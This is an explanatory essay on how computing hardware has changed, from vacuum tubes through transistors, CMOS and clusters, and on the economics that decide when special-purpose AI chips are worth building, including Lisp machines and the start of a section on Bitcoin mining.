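# How computing hardware changes and what decides which AI chips are chosen

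## What a compute substrate is

A compute substrate is the kind of physical device and chip architecture on which a computation runs. The first electronic computers switched currents with vacuum tubes. Transistors, which do the same job inside a solid piece of semiconductor, replaced the tubes, and in the 1970s manufacturers began to fit a whole general-purpose processor onto one chip. Most software ran on such processors for decades, but companies now train and run their large AI models mainly on graphics processors and on chips designed only for AI. *AI Chips*, a 2020 survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that running an AI application on older or general-purpose chips costs tens to thousands of times as much as running it on leading-edge AI chips.

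Hardware can change at three levels. The deepest is the device that does the switching, which changed when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The next is the chip architecture, which changes when designers arrange the same transistors into a different kind of processor. The shallowest is the vendor or generation, which changes when a buyer replaces a chip with its successor or with a rival's chip of the same kind.

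How much work a hardware change creates for the user depends on the level at which it happens. A program contains nothing about the physics of the switches beneath it, but moving it to another architecture often means rewriting it. Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing*, call moving existing code to graphics processors tedious, since programmers often have to revise the algorithm as well. Even moving to a rival's chip of the same kind can cause trouble, because each vendor supplies its own programming tools. The money, time and risk of moving software and staff to another kind of chip make up the switching cost. But the gain from switching may be far larger than ordinary progress would bring. CSET equates a chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor with 26 years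 of improvement in such processors.

Some writers on AI safety use "substrate" more broadly to mean everything beneath the abstract algorithm, including layers of software and memory that programmers normally ignore. The narrower sense is enough to discuss why buyers choose one chip over another.

### What each kind of chip gives up

A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose processor, built to run any program reasonably well. It fetches instructions from memory, works out what each one means and carries it out. This generality takes energy and chip area. Fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition, according to Dally, Turakhia and Han in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. From photographs of the silicon in four generations of AMD processors, sold between 2017 and 2022, Hanindhito and colleagues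 estimate that arithmetic circuits fill less than 5% of the area. Most of the rest stores data nearby, moves it, or predicts which instruction will come next.

An accelerator is any chip that takes over a class of calculations from the CPU. The most common is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor originally made for graphics that does many simple calculations in parallel. In an Nvidia GPU, 32 streams of calculation share overhead by following the same instructions in lockstep, each on its own data. If the streams take different branches of the program, the GPU runs the branches one after another and loses efficiency. Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that a typical GPU runs at about a third of a typical CPU's clock rate but does roughly 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. The GPU is therefore much faster at large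 amounts of similar work, but slower at a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Programmers use GPUs through platforms such as CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computation on its GPUs.

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Hanindhito and colleagues use the term for any chip whose circuits are fixed at the factory, which includes ordinary CPUs, but in discussions of AI chips it nearly always has the narrower meaning. The best-known example is Google's AI accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The unit that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) took up 24% of the first TPU's area, about five times the share that arithmetic takes up on a CPU.

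An ASIC offers the highest speed and efficiency, but its owner cannot change it after it is made. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a chip fitted too closely to current models will run later ones poorly, while making it more programmable reduces the efficiency that justified building it. Development can also take several years, according to *The Role of Advanced Computer Architectures in Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Workloads* (2025). The maker must also pay a large fixed design cost, known as non-recurring engineering cost, before selling any chips. Estimates of this cost vary. Thompson and Spanuth give about $80 million for a specialised chip on leading-edge technology in 2018, while the industry estimates collected by Hanindhito and colleagues range from $28.5 million for the 65-nanometre manufacturing process to $297.8 million at 7 nanometres and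 about $542 million at 5. Both sources show that design costs are far higher for newer processes, so a chip with few buyers has a high design cost per unit.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026) describes it as a middle ground between the flexible GPU and the efficient ASIC. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented a set of test circuits both on a commercial FPGA and as ASIC designs, all at 90 nanometres. For plain logic, the FPGA version needed on average 35 times the silicon area, was three to four times slower and used about 14 times the power in switching. Ready-made blocks for multiplication and memory reduced the area difference to as little as 18 times, and Kuon and Rose thought that heavy use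 of these blocks might bring it below five. FPGA makers have since added blocks for machine learning, so the gap for AI work today may well be smaller.

These types of chip now overlap. Since its Volta generation of 2018, Nvidia has built its GPUs with Tensor Cores, units that only multiply matrices. On the first of these chips, the Tensor Cores had about four times the peak speed of the ordinary GPU cores at the same precision. The modern AI GPU is therefore partly a special-purpose chip, and moving from a GPU to a TPU is a smaller change than one might expect from their names.

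### Which calculations suit special hardware

Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation worth moving off the CPU:

- parallelism: many of the steps can run at the same time;
- regularity: the steps are stable and arrive at predictable intervals;
- locality: the chip needs few memory accesses for a given amount of calculation;
- tolerance of low precision: the result survives if the numbers have fewer significant digits.

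Neural networks, the basis of current AI, have all four because they mostly multiply matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. None depends on the result of another, and their order is known in advance. The two matrices contain only two million numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it. Successive generations of Nvidia's Tensor Cores have gone from 16-bit precision to 8-bit and lower. Multipliers for shorter numbers need fewer transistors, so more multipliers fit on a chip.

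Databases are the counter-example. An expert interviewed by Thompson and Spanuth said that people had known for decades that a specialized database processor would be useful, but that database calculations suit such a chip poorly. Demand for a faster chip is not enough if the calculations are not parallel or regular.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975 that transistor density would double every two years. Because a chip's cost was proportional to its area at the time, Hanindhito and colleagues read the law as an economic forecast that computing power would double every two years at the same price.

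More transistors in the same space ought to have meant more heat. Dennard scaling, a set of rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974, explains why for thirty years they did not. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × f × V²

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), f the clock frequency and V the voltage. Shrink the transistor by a factor κ, and C and V both fall by κ while f can rise by κ. Power per transistor then changes by (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²), which is 1/κ². Since κ² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the heat per unit of area stays where it was. With κ at about 1.4, each step doubled the number of transistors and made them some 40% faster, with no extra heat to remove.

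The rule failed in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on, and if designers lower that threshold, current leaks through the transistor while it is off. With V held constant, the formula gives heat per area that grows by a factor of κ² at each step if clock speed keeps rising, and by κ even if clock speed stays the same. According to one 2002 forecast, Intel's Pentium 4 design would reach 10 gigahertz by 2005. At 3.8 gigahertz it already gave off 105 watts per square centimetre, comparable to the core of a nuclear reactor. Manufacturers stopped trying to raise clock speed and instead put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only programs that can divide their work among the cores.

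Thompson and Spanuth estimate that CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year at the peak of Moore's law, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies performance per dollar by about 50 and the slower rate by about two.

Moore's law has held up better than Dennard scaling, at least as a count of transistors. Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2018 had 21 billion transistors, and the Blackwell generation of 2024 has 208 billion. But Blackwell reaches that count by joining two full-sized pieces of silicon, and chips no longer gain transistors at a constant price. The main loss in the mid-2000s was the automatic gain in single-core speed. Chips that do thousands of things at once could still use additional transistors to do more work.

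### Memory, training and inference

A chip has to wait when its memory can't supply data as fast as the chip can process it. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, has therefore become a limit on AI chips separate from their arithmetic speed. Most large AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. HBM is fast because its wide connection to the processor carries many bits at once. Nvidia's M40 GPU of 2015 had conventional graphics memory with a connection 384 bits wide and read 288 gigabytes a second. The P100 of the following year had HBM with a connection 4,096 bits wide and read 732 gigabytes a second, although its memory clock was about half as fast.

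Arithmetic speed has still grown faster than memory bandwidth. Between the Volta and Blackwell generations, the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU rose 18-fold and its memory bandwidth about ninefold, according to specifications tabulated by Hanindhito and colleagues. Comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed alone can therefore mislead, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit the supply of a chip even when its processors are plentiful.

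How much each quality counts depends on the job. Training fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to data, and inference runs the finished model. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) points out that energy use may decide whether a vision system can run on a phone but matter little while a data centre trains it. Similarly, a moving vehicle needs an answer at once, but its training can wait. He treats training and inference as separate but overlapping markets. He judged FPGAs and ASICs weaker for training because they lacked enough precision and memory bandwidth. Those were limits of particular designs, since Google had already added HBM and support for training to its second TPU in 2017.

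### Two explanations and three kinds of scarcity

There are two competing explanations for why computing hardware has changed since the vacuum tube. One is that users leave a kind of hardware when it is scarce or exhausted. The other is that they leave because a new kind is better, easier to use or cheaper, even if nothing is wrong with the old one.

Scarcity covers three different conditions. Room for improvement can run out, as it did for the single CPU core when Dennard scaling failed. Factories can be unable to make enough of a good chip. Or a government can deny access by law, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced AI chips for China. The rival explanation also has three parts: quality (speed, efficiency and reliability), convenience (ease of programming and of obtaining the chip) and cost (the price per unit of useful work).

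Engineers tend to give the exhaustion account. Dally and colleagues call accelerators one of the few remaining ways to improve performance now that Moore's law has ended. Thompson and Spanuth argue that as CPUs improve more slowly, users move towards special chips, because a costly design has longer to pay for itself before the CPU catches up. The two explanations overlap here, since exhaustion works by changing what is cheapest. But Thompson and Spanuth also report that gamers, military users and cryptocurrency miners took up special chips when few others did, because speed was worth so much to them. Gamers were buying GPUs before 2000, when CPU clock rates were still climbing steeply, so exhaustion cannot explain those purchases.

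The two accounts differ on when users should switch. If exhaustion drives a change, users should stay with the old hardware while it improves quickly and leave once that improvement slows. If they leave while it is still improving quickly, that is evidence that quality, convenience or cost drove the change. So is a gain too large for the old hardware to have matched at its former pace.

If a shortage made buyers switch chips, there should be waiting lists and prices well above normal, and buyers should return to the old chip when supply recovers. A chip in short supply is also expensive and inconvenient, so price or convenience could explain the same switch. Scarcity is the explanation only if the buyer would have preferred the old chip at its ordinary price. Legal bans offer the clearest comparison because they apply to only some buyers. If buyers under a ban switch to a chip that buyers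 elsewhere reject, the ban is the most likely cause.

Databases have stayed on CPUs even as CPU improvement has slowed, so the exhaustion of one substrate is not enough to cause a change when no suitable alternative exists. Convenience is not always enough either. Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with up to 72 simple cores, executed the same instructions as Intel's ordinary server chips, so existing programs could run on it without a rewrite. It was less convenient than it looked, because programmers still had to tune their code to get the speed they had bought the chip for. GPUs outcompeted it even though they did require a rewrite, and Intel dropped the line in 2020.

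## From vacuum tubes to transistors and CMOS

In a vacuum tube, a filament heats a metal surface until it gives off electrons. The electrons cross a vacuum to a second electrode, and the voltage on a wire grid in between lets them through or stops them. The filament has to stay hot even when the tube is idle, so every tube uses power and gives off heat all the time. The hot surface also gradually loses its ability to emit electrons, and sometimes the filament burns out.

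A vacuum tube may last for years, but a computer needs thousands of them, and a single failure can stop it. If tubes fail independently at a steady rate, the average time between failures is the average life of a tube divided by the number of tubes. With a generous average life of 100,000 hours, a machine with 2,000 tubes would fail about every 50 hours, and one with 49,000 tubes about every two hours.

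IBM's AN/FSQ-7, the computer that ran the American air-defence network SAGE from 1958, had 49,000 tubes. *Era 1 and Era 2 Breakthroughs and Failures*, a set of research notes by michalbrennek, gives its weight as 250 tons and its power draw as up to 3 megawatts. Each site had two of the machines, so that one could take over when the other failed, and the network stayed in service until the early 1980s. Tubes could therefore work reliably even at this scale, but only for a customer who could afford a second machine at each site.

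The worst reliability problem was in memory, and engineers solved it before transistors arrived. IBM's first scientific computer, the 701 of 1952, stored data as spots of charge on 72 cathode-ray tubes, and the Computer History Museum partly blames these tubes for the machine's poor early reliability. Its memory failed about every fifteen minutes, according to michalbrennek. In 1953 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replaced similar tubes in their Whirlwind computer with magnetic cores, small rings that each store a bit as a direction of magnetisation. This cut memory maintenance from four hours a day to two hours a week. So the tube machines that transistors replaced were much better than those of five years earlier.

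### Who paid for early transistors

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. A transistor has no filament to heat and can be far smaller than a tube, but in the early 1950s it cost several times as much. The first buyers were mainly hearing-aid makers and the armed forces, who cared more about size and heat than price.

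Computer makers had to learn a new kind of circuit design. The IBM engineer Logue (1970) recalled that his group had a working family of transistor logic circuits by June 1953 and that IBM asked him that summer to organise a course on transistors and magnetic cores for 28 engineers. IBM demonstrated an experimental transistor version of one of its calculators in October 1954, according to the website History of Information, but did not sell it. IBM's first transistor product, the 608 calculator, reached customers in December 1957. It used 90% less power than comparable tube models and took up half the space, yet IBM delivered only a few dozen.

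Government contracts created a stronger reason to switch, and weapons laboratories paid for much of the early work on large transistor computers. In 1955 IBM lost a bid to build a very fast computer, the LARC, for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. The winner, Remington Rand, first tried to build it with magnetic amplifiers, another solid-state alternative to tubes, and then had to redesign it with transistors. History of Computer Communications, a history website, reports that the LARC arrived in 1960 and cost $19 million instead of the estimated $2.85 million. The year after losing the LARC bid, IBM won a contract for an even more ambitious transistor machine, Stretch, for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Stretch was also a commercial failure, and it ran about 30 times as fast as IBM's 704 instead of the promised 100 times.

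In 1957 IBM made it company policy to use solid-state circuits in all new development and to announce no more commercial machines based mainly on tubes. By then, according to History of Information, the company was satisfied that transistors were reliable. IBM had barely begun to sell transistor products at the time and was about to deliver a new large tube computer, the 709.

### The same computer in tubes and in transistors

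The 709 had a short life because IBM replaced it with a transistor version, the 7090, at the end of 1959. According to Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090*, a subcontractor on the American missile-warning radar network had to use transistor computers under the terms of its work. IBM designed the 7090 quickly to meet that demand, reusing the memory and power supplies from Stretch.

The two machines had nearly the same instruction set, which makes them an unusually good comparison. As part of a survey of American computers, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories collected detailed reports from users of both. Its *IBM 709* (1961) contains reports from more than twenty sites. Livermore and Space Technology Laboratories, a missile contractor in California, reported on both machines.

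| | IBM 709 (tubes) | IBM 7090 (transistors) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point addition | 24 microseconds | 4.36 microseconds |
| Memory cycle | 12 microseconds | 2.18 microseconds |
| Monthly rent, Space Technology Laboratories | $53,900 | $66,100 |
| Purchase price, same site | $2,558,800 | $2,949,000 |
| Power, Livermore | 134 kW | 28 kW |
| Floor area, Livermore | 250 square feet | 200 square feet |

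(For the 709 at Livermore, the survey prints 192 kW and 134 kVA. Real power cannot exceed the kVA figure, so the two numbers must have changed places.)

IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), a bulletin for customers, claimed that the 7090 was at least five times as fast as the 709. The bulletin's timings imply a factor of five for addition and about seven for multiplication and division. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, used the 7090 and gives a lower estimate. Its page on the laboratory's computers, *Just add "0"*, describes the 7090 as about four times as powerful as the 709.

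Transistors explain only part of this gain. An addition takes exactly two memory cycles on both machines, so addition sped up by the same factor as memory, whose cycle time fell from 12 microseconds to 2.18. Both machines used magnetic-core memory. Transistor circuits helped drive the 7090's cores faster, but the cores themselves and the memory's design had also improved.

The transistor machine cost more than the vacuum-tube machine. At Space Technology Laboratories, the rent rose by 23% and the purchase price by 15%, while Computer History Wiki puts the increase in cost at a third. In BRL's price lists, the central processor rented for $16,975 a month, up from $10,000, but the power units cost $1,600, down from about $3,800, and the main memory cost almost the same as before. Transistor logic was therefore probably still more expensive to buy in 1960, though the saving on power supplies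 offset part of the difference.

For anyone with enough work to fill the machine, the transistor computer was already cheaper per calculation. At five times the speed for 23% more rent, each calculation cost about a quarter as much. Even with CERN's factor of four, it cost less than a third as much. The price of a single transistor relative to a tube matters less, and transistors did not become cheaper than tubes on a single date, because the fast ones used in computers stayed expensive for longer than the cheap ones used in radios.

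Power fell by almost 80% at Livermore, slightly more than the 70% maximum IBM had advertised. Because the new machine was also faster, the energy per calculation fell more than twentyfold. But electricity was a small part of the cost. Livermore ran its computers around the clock, and at about a cent per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid at the time, saving 106 kilowatts was worth less than $1,000 a month. The new machines saved less space than the maximum of half that IBM had advertised. Livermore's took up 20% less floor space, and the one at Space Technology Laboratories took up 15% less.

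The evidence that transistors made computers more reliable is mixed. General Electric's missile department in Philadelphia ran its transistorized 7090 for an average of 110 hours between errors in the summer of 1960. Several sites with the tube-based 709 reported only 3.5 to 10 hours, although the University of California, Los Angeles, reported 75. The 7090's figure is impressive given that its arithmetic unit had 20,000 transistors, while the 709's had 2,000 tubes and 14,500 diodes. But General Electric got good results in only 92% of the hours in which it tried to run the machine, while the median 709 site reported about 95%. This comparison is weak, because General Electric's 7090 was new and sites may have counted errors differently, but it doesn't support the idea that tube computers had become too unreliable to use.

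Switching from the 709 to the 7090 was easy because the 7090 ran 709 programs unchanged, apart from a few instructions for devices it lacked. An internal IBM paper on the market for Stretch noted that customers were reluctant to reprogram completely, and could instead double or triple their computing by running extra shifts or adding machines. Price also mattered. A survey in 1958 found only 30 possible customers for Stretch at around $200,000 a month, but over 100 at $100,000. The 7090 rented for about a third less than the lower figure and needed almost no reprogramming. Renting also reduced the risk, since a customer could return a 709 without finding a buyer for it.

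Users replaced the 709 quickly. The Federal Aviation Agency finished installing one in September 1959 and planned to replace it in March 1961. Ford's aerospace division accepted its 709 in March 1960 and soon planned to replace it too. At least seven 709 sites in BRL's survey expected to get a 7090, and two more were considering one.

The waiting list was for the new machine, which took 18 to 24 months to deliver, and none of this suggests a shortage of tubes. It is more plausible that tube computers were nearing a technical limit. The 709 added no faster than the 704 of 1955 and improved mainly on its input and output, and larger machines were harder to keep running because they had more tubes that could fail. But this limit was gradual, SAGE had overcome it by spending more money, and IBM had begun its transistor work while tube computers were still improving fast. Buyers switched mostly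 because the 7090 gave them several times as much computing for slightly more rent, without requiring new programs.

Philco pioneered a fast type of transistor and sold large transistor computers before IBM, but this lead did not win it the market. It announced its computer in 1957 and had sold only 43 of the series by 1964. michalbrennek attributes Philco's weak sales to IBM's greater resources for development, support and marketing. Control Data did better with its 1604 of 1960, which cost under $1 million, about a third of the price of an IBM 7090.

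### From germanium to silicon

Most of these early computers used germanium transistors. Germanium melts at a lower temperature than silicon and was easier to purify, and its electrons move faster, so the transistors switched quickly. But current leaks through a germanium transistor even when it is off, and the leakage grows quickly as the device warms up, so most germanium transistors became unusable well below the boiling point of water. Silicon transistors work at much higher temperatures. Texas Instruments began selling them in 1954, and the armed forces paid high prices for them because missiles and aircraft get hot.

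Silicon won the rest of the market through manufacturing. Silicon heated in oxygen grows a thin, stable layer of glass that insulates and protects its surface, while germanium's oxide dissolves in water. In 1959 Jean Hoerni at Fairchild Semiconductor used this layer to make flat transistors whose sensitive junctions stayed sealed under the oxide. His colleague Robert Noyce then proposed running metal wires over the oxide to connect several transistors on one piece of silicon. Factories could print the resulting integrated circuits in quantity. By 1964 Control Data was using silicon transistors in its 6600, then the fastest computer in the world.

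Computer makers had enough germanium, and germanium transistors were still getting faster. High temperatures limited them, which mattered most to military buyers. For everyone else, silicon's advantage was that it could become much cheaper per transistor.

### Why buyers accepted slower mainframes

Mainframes, the large central computers of banks, airlines and governments, used bipolar transistors until the 1990s. In a bipolar transistor, a small current controls a larger one. The fastest bipolar circuits steered a constant current down one of two paths, so they switched quickly but used power even when they weren't switching.

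CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits use a different transistor, in which the voltage on an insulated gate controls the current. Designers pair two opposite types so that one is off whenever the other is on, which means almost no current flows except during switching. Frank Wanlass at Fairchild invented the arrangement in 1963, but early CMOS was slow and was used mainly in products such as digital watches, where battery life mattered more than speed.

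CMOS improved faster because Dennard scaling applies to its transistors. Bipolar circuits also became faster, but they drew current constantly, and the resulting heat made them difficult to pack closely. By the 1980s IBM was cooling its largest mainframes with water, and a single processor was spread across hundreds of chips. Signals lost time travelling between the chips, so the heat also limited speed.

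IBM shipped the first CMOS mainframes in its main System/390 line in 1994. Each processor was several times slower than one in IBM's best bipolar machine, and the company's CMOS processors did not clearly overtake its bipolar ones until the G5 generation of 1998. Many customers still bought the new machines, which ran existing programs, needed only air cooling, took much less space and power, and cost less for a given amount of total work. IBM also sold a way to link several mainframes so that they shared the same data. A bank that handles thousands of separate transactions can divide them among slower processors without much loss.

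This did not work for every job, because a long overnight calculation that ran on one processor took longer. Hitachi kept making mainframes with bipolar circuits, and in 1995 it released Skyline, whose processors were far faster than IBM's. Skyline sold well to customers who needed that speed, until IBM's CMOS machines caught up.

CMOS eventually replaced bipolar technology in mainframes because it was produced in much greater volume. Mainframe makers sold thousands of machines, while CMOS factories also supplied memory and processors for many millions of personal computers. In the National Research Council's *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005), William Siegle of the chip maker AMD compared two of his company's processors from 1991 and 2003. The clock rate rose from about 33 megahertz to 2 gigahertz, roughly 40% a year, and the number of transistors rose from 200,000 to 100 million. Some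 of the design ideas, such as layers of fast memory near the processor, had come from mainframes twenty years earlier. Over the same period, the cost of a factory rose from a few hundred million dollars to over $2 billion, and Siegle thought a company needed about $7 billion in yearly revenue to own one. Mainframe sales alone could not support a separate bipolar technology at those costs.

Bipolar mainframes came closer to a physical limit than tube computers had, because cooling restricted how tightly designers could pack the circuits. Yet Skyline shows that buyers willing to pay could still get more speed. IBM gave up bipolar several years before CMOS overtook it in speed, because bipolar was expensive and CMOS was improving faster.

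### From vector supercomputers to clusters

Supercomputers went through a related change in architecture, from vector machines to clusters. A vector supercomputer, such as those Cray Research had built since 1976, applies one instruction to a whole column of numbers. This suits weather models and other physical simulations, which repeat the same arithmetic at many points in space. The processors were expensive and sold in small numbers. A cluster connects many ordinary microprocessors through a network and divides the problem among them.

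Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling built Beowulf, an influential early cluster, for NASA in 1994. *Era 6 and Era 7* describes it as 16 Intel 486 processors joined by ordinary office networking, with a total speed of about 500 million calculations a second. One processor of Cray's 1991 C90 had a peak speed of about twice that. But Beowulf used mass-market parts that were improving every year, and its operating system, Linux, was free for any number of processors.

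Clusters were harder to program than vector machines. A vector machine's software could often find suitable loops by itself, but on a cluster the programmer had to divide up the data and program the messages between processors. At first every maker had its own system for these messages, so programs had to be rewritten when users switched makers. In 1994 a group of manufacturers and national laboratories published a common standard, the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Rewriting a program for MPI was still a lot of work, but the new version would run on almost any later cluster.

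Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research for $740 million in February 1996. By 2000 the fastest computer in the world was ASCI White at Livermore, a cluster of 8,192 IBM processors.

Vector machines could still improve, however. The Earth Simulator, which the Japanese company NEC completed in 2002 with 5,120 vector processors, was the fastest computer in the world for more than two years. It reached 35.9 trillion calculations a second on the standard test, 88% of its theoretical peak. ASCI White had reached 4.9 trillion when first ranked, or 40% of its peak, and about 7.2 trillion after tuning. NEC had by then moved its vector processors to CMOS too, so the design could benefit from the better transistors.

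The Earth Simulator cost about ¥60 billion, roughly $500 million at the time, which few customers could pay. In November 2004 IBM's Blue Gene/L overtook it with 70.7 trillion calculations a second. Blue Gene/L connected more than 32,000 processor cores of a type designed for embedded devices. Each core ran at 700 megahertz and was much slower than a vector processor, but it was cheap and used little power. Vector processors were also easier to use well, but they lost because a buyer could get more total computing for the same money from many slower chips.

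## When a special-purpose chip pays: Lisp machines and Bitcoin miners

Bipolar mainframes and vector supercomputers gave way to chips that were individually slower but sold in far larger numbers. The maker of a special-purpose chip faces the same problem, because few buyers share the fixed design cost and CPUs get faster every year while the special-purpose chip does not. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* gives a simple economic model of when such a chip is still worth buying. Thompson and Spanuth derive the model in full in the 2018 working paper.

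In the model, a buyer can either buy a special chip that is fast from the start and use it for T years, or spend the same money on a CPU and keep replacing it with newer, faster ones. Prices determine T. If the special chip costs as much as three CPUs, and the buyer replaces a CPU every four years, the same money would pay for twelve years of CPUs, so T is twelve.

The special chip runs at a constant speed Ps and does Ps × T work in total. The CPU starts at speed Pu and improves at a continuous rate r, so after t years its speed is Pu × e^(rt). Adding up its work from year 0 to year T gives Pu × (e^(rT) − 1) / r. The special chip is therefore the better purchase if

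Ps × T ≥ Pu × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

Dividing both sides by Pu × T gives the speed-up that the special chip needs on the day of purchase:

Ps / Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The rate r is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement, so it is 0.392 for 48% a year and 0.077 for 8%. If T is five years and CPUs improve by 48% a year, they become about seven times as fast over that period, and the special chip must start about 3.1 times as fast to do as much work. At 8% a year, CPUs become only about 1.5 times as fast, and the special chip needs to start only 1.2 times as fast.

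### How many chips it takes

The price of a special chip depends on how many the maker sells. Thompson and Spanuth assume that any chip costs $50 to manufacture, that each CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs, and that buyers replace CPUs every four years. They also assume that a special chip made with an older manufacturing process costs $30 million to design. If the maker sells N special chips, T is 2 × (1 + 600,000 / N) years. Substituting this into the inequality gives the smallest N at which the special chip pays. The years of use in the table come from the same formula.

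| Speed-up over a CPU | Chips needed, CPUs improving 48% a year | Years of use | Chips needed, CPUs improving 8% a year | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

When CPUs were improving fastest, a special-purpose chip with a market of about 83,000 units had to be 100 times as fast as a CPU to be worth building. With CPUs improving more slowly, a chip with almost the same market only has to be twice as fast.

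The model's weak point is that it can assume an unrealistically long period of use. If the maker sells 15,000 chips, each one carries $2,000 of design cost and sells for about 20 times the price of a CPU. The buyer would have to use it for 82 years to match the CPUs that the same money could buy, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. If the work can run in parallel, a more realistic alternative is to buy the 20 CPUs at once and replace all the hardware after four years. The special chip is then worth buying if its speed-up is larger than the price ratio. On the same cost figures, the maker would have to sell about 3,000 chips for a 100-fold speed-up, 32,000 for a 10-fold one and 200,000 for a 2-fold one, however fast CPUs improve.

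The rate of CPU improvement matters less in this version, but it still matters because CPUs get faster while engineers design the special chip and while the maker builds up sales. So the drop from 1,000,000 chips to 81,000 probably exaggerates how much the slowdown in CPU improvement helped special hardware.

The 8% figure is also uncertain. It comes from a quality-adjusted price index of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Thompson and Spanuth note that economists disagree about how to calculate such numbers. They also cite a standard speed benchmark on which processors improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year afterwards. At 22%, the model gives about 280,000 chips for a 2-fold speed-up, over three times as many as at 8%. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, counted new types of chips and cloud computing, and found that the cost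 of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Their measure includes the chips that people were switching to, so it is compatible with a slowdown in CPUs, but it suggests that users had good alternatives by then.

The number of chips needed is proportional to the design cost. A design on the most advanced process of 2018 cost about $80 million, which would multiply every chip count in the table by 2.7. Software adds to the fixed cost. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, which hardly changes the result. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million, or 16 times the chip design cost used in the table. Users who have paid for a rewrite also have a reason to stay with the special chip, even if CPUs start improving quickly again.

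Some special-purpose chips fail even though they are fast. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, whose first large market was Sony's PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. IBM ended the line three years later, partly because programmers found it difficult to use. CPU improvement had already slowed by then, so such a slowdown does not guarantee a market for special-purpose chips.

### Lisp machines

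Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy designed in 1958, was the main language of American AI research until the late 1980s. A variable in a Lisp program can hold a number and later a list, so the computer has to check the type of data before operating on it. It also has to find and reuse memory that the program no longer needs. Both tasks took many extra instructions on the computers of the 1970s.

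Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore built a computer specially for Lisp. Each word of memory had a few extra bits to mark what it contained, and the computer's circuits could check these tags while they did the arithmetic. Two companies that grew out of the project, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., began selling such computers in the early 1980s, and Xerox and Texas Instruments sold their own. A machine cost from about $50,000 to well over $100,000. The industry had sold perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988.

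Lisp machines were convenient to program. Nearly all of their software was written in Lisp, including the operating system, so a programmer could stop a running program, inspect any part of it, change it and continue. Many users thought they were the best computers of the time for developing software.

Ordinary workstations, such as those from Sun Microsystems, used mass-produced microprocessors and cost much less than Lisp machines. In the mid-1980s companies such as Lucid and Franz began selling good Lisp compilers for them, and by about 1987 a workstation could run many Lisp programs at roughly the speed of a Lisp machine. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Texas Instruments and Symbolics both put a Lisp processor on a single chip in the late 1980s, which reduced manufacturing costs, but each company still had to pay for its own chip design. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

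All three quantities in the model were unfavourable for Lisp machines. The speed-up was small because Lisp programs of this kind follow chains of links through memory, and each step depends on the one before. Special circuits could remove the time spent checking types, but they couldn't do a thousand steps at once. Sales were tiny and split among several incompatible designs.

CPUs were also improving by 52% a year. At that rate, new workstations catch up with a machine three times as fast in about two years and seven months. If buyers replace workstations every four years, a machine that costs three times as much as a workstation must start out about 30 times as fast to satisfy the inequality.

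The market for Lisp machines also collapsed because demand for the programs themselves fell, a cause the model leaves out. Many commercial buyers wanted expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, but these often disappointed them. The US Defense Department also cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. Even a much better Lisp machine would have lost customers. But Lisp compilers for workstations continued to sell after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, so at least some users must have kept the language and changed the hardware. Companies usually preferred to run finished expert systems on computers they already owned, and several suppliers rewrote their products in C, a more widely used language, to make this possible.

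### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency that started in January 2009, keeps track of payments in a shared record instead of through a central bank. In a process called mining, computers compete to add the next block of payments to the record, and the owner of the winning computer receives new bitcoins. The computer changes one number in the block's header, runs the header twice through SHA-256, a standard function with an unpredictable result, and checks whether the result is below a threshold. If it isn't, the computer tries another number. Each attempt is called a hash. Bitcoin's software adjusts the threshold about every two weeks so that the network as a whole finds a block every ten minutes on average.

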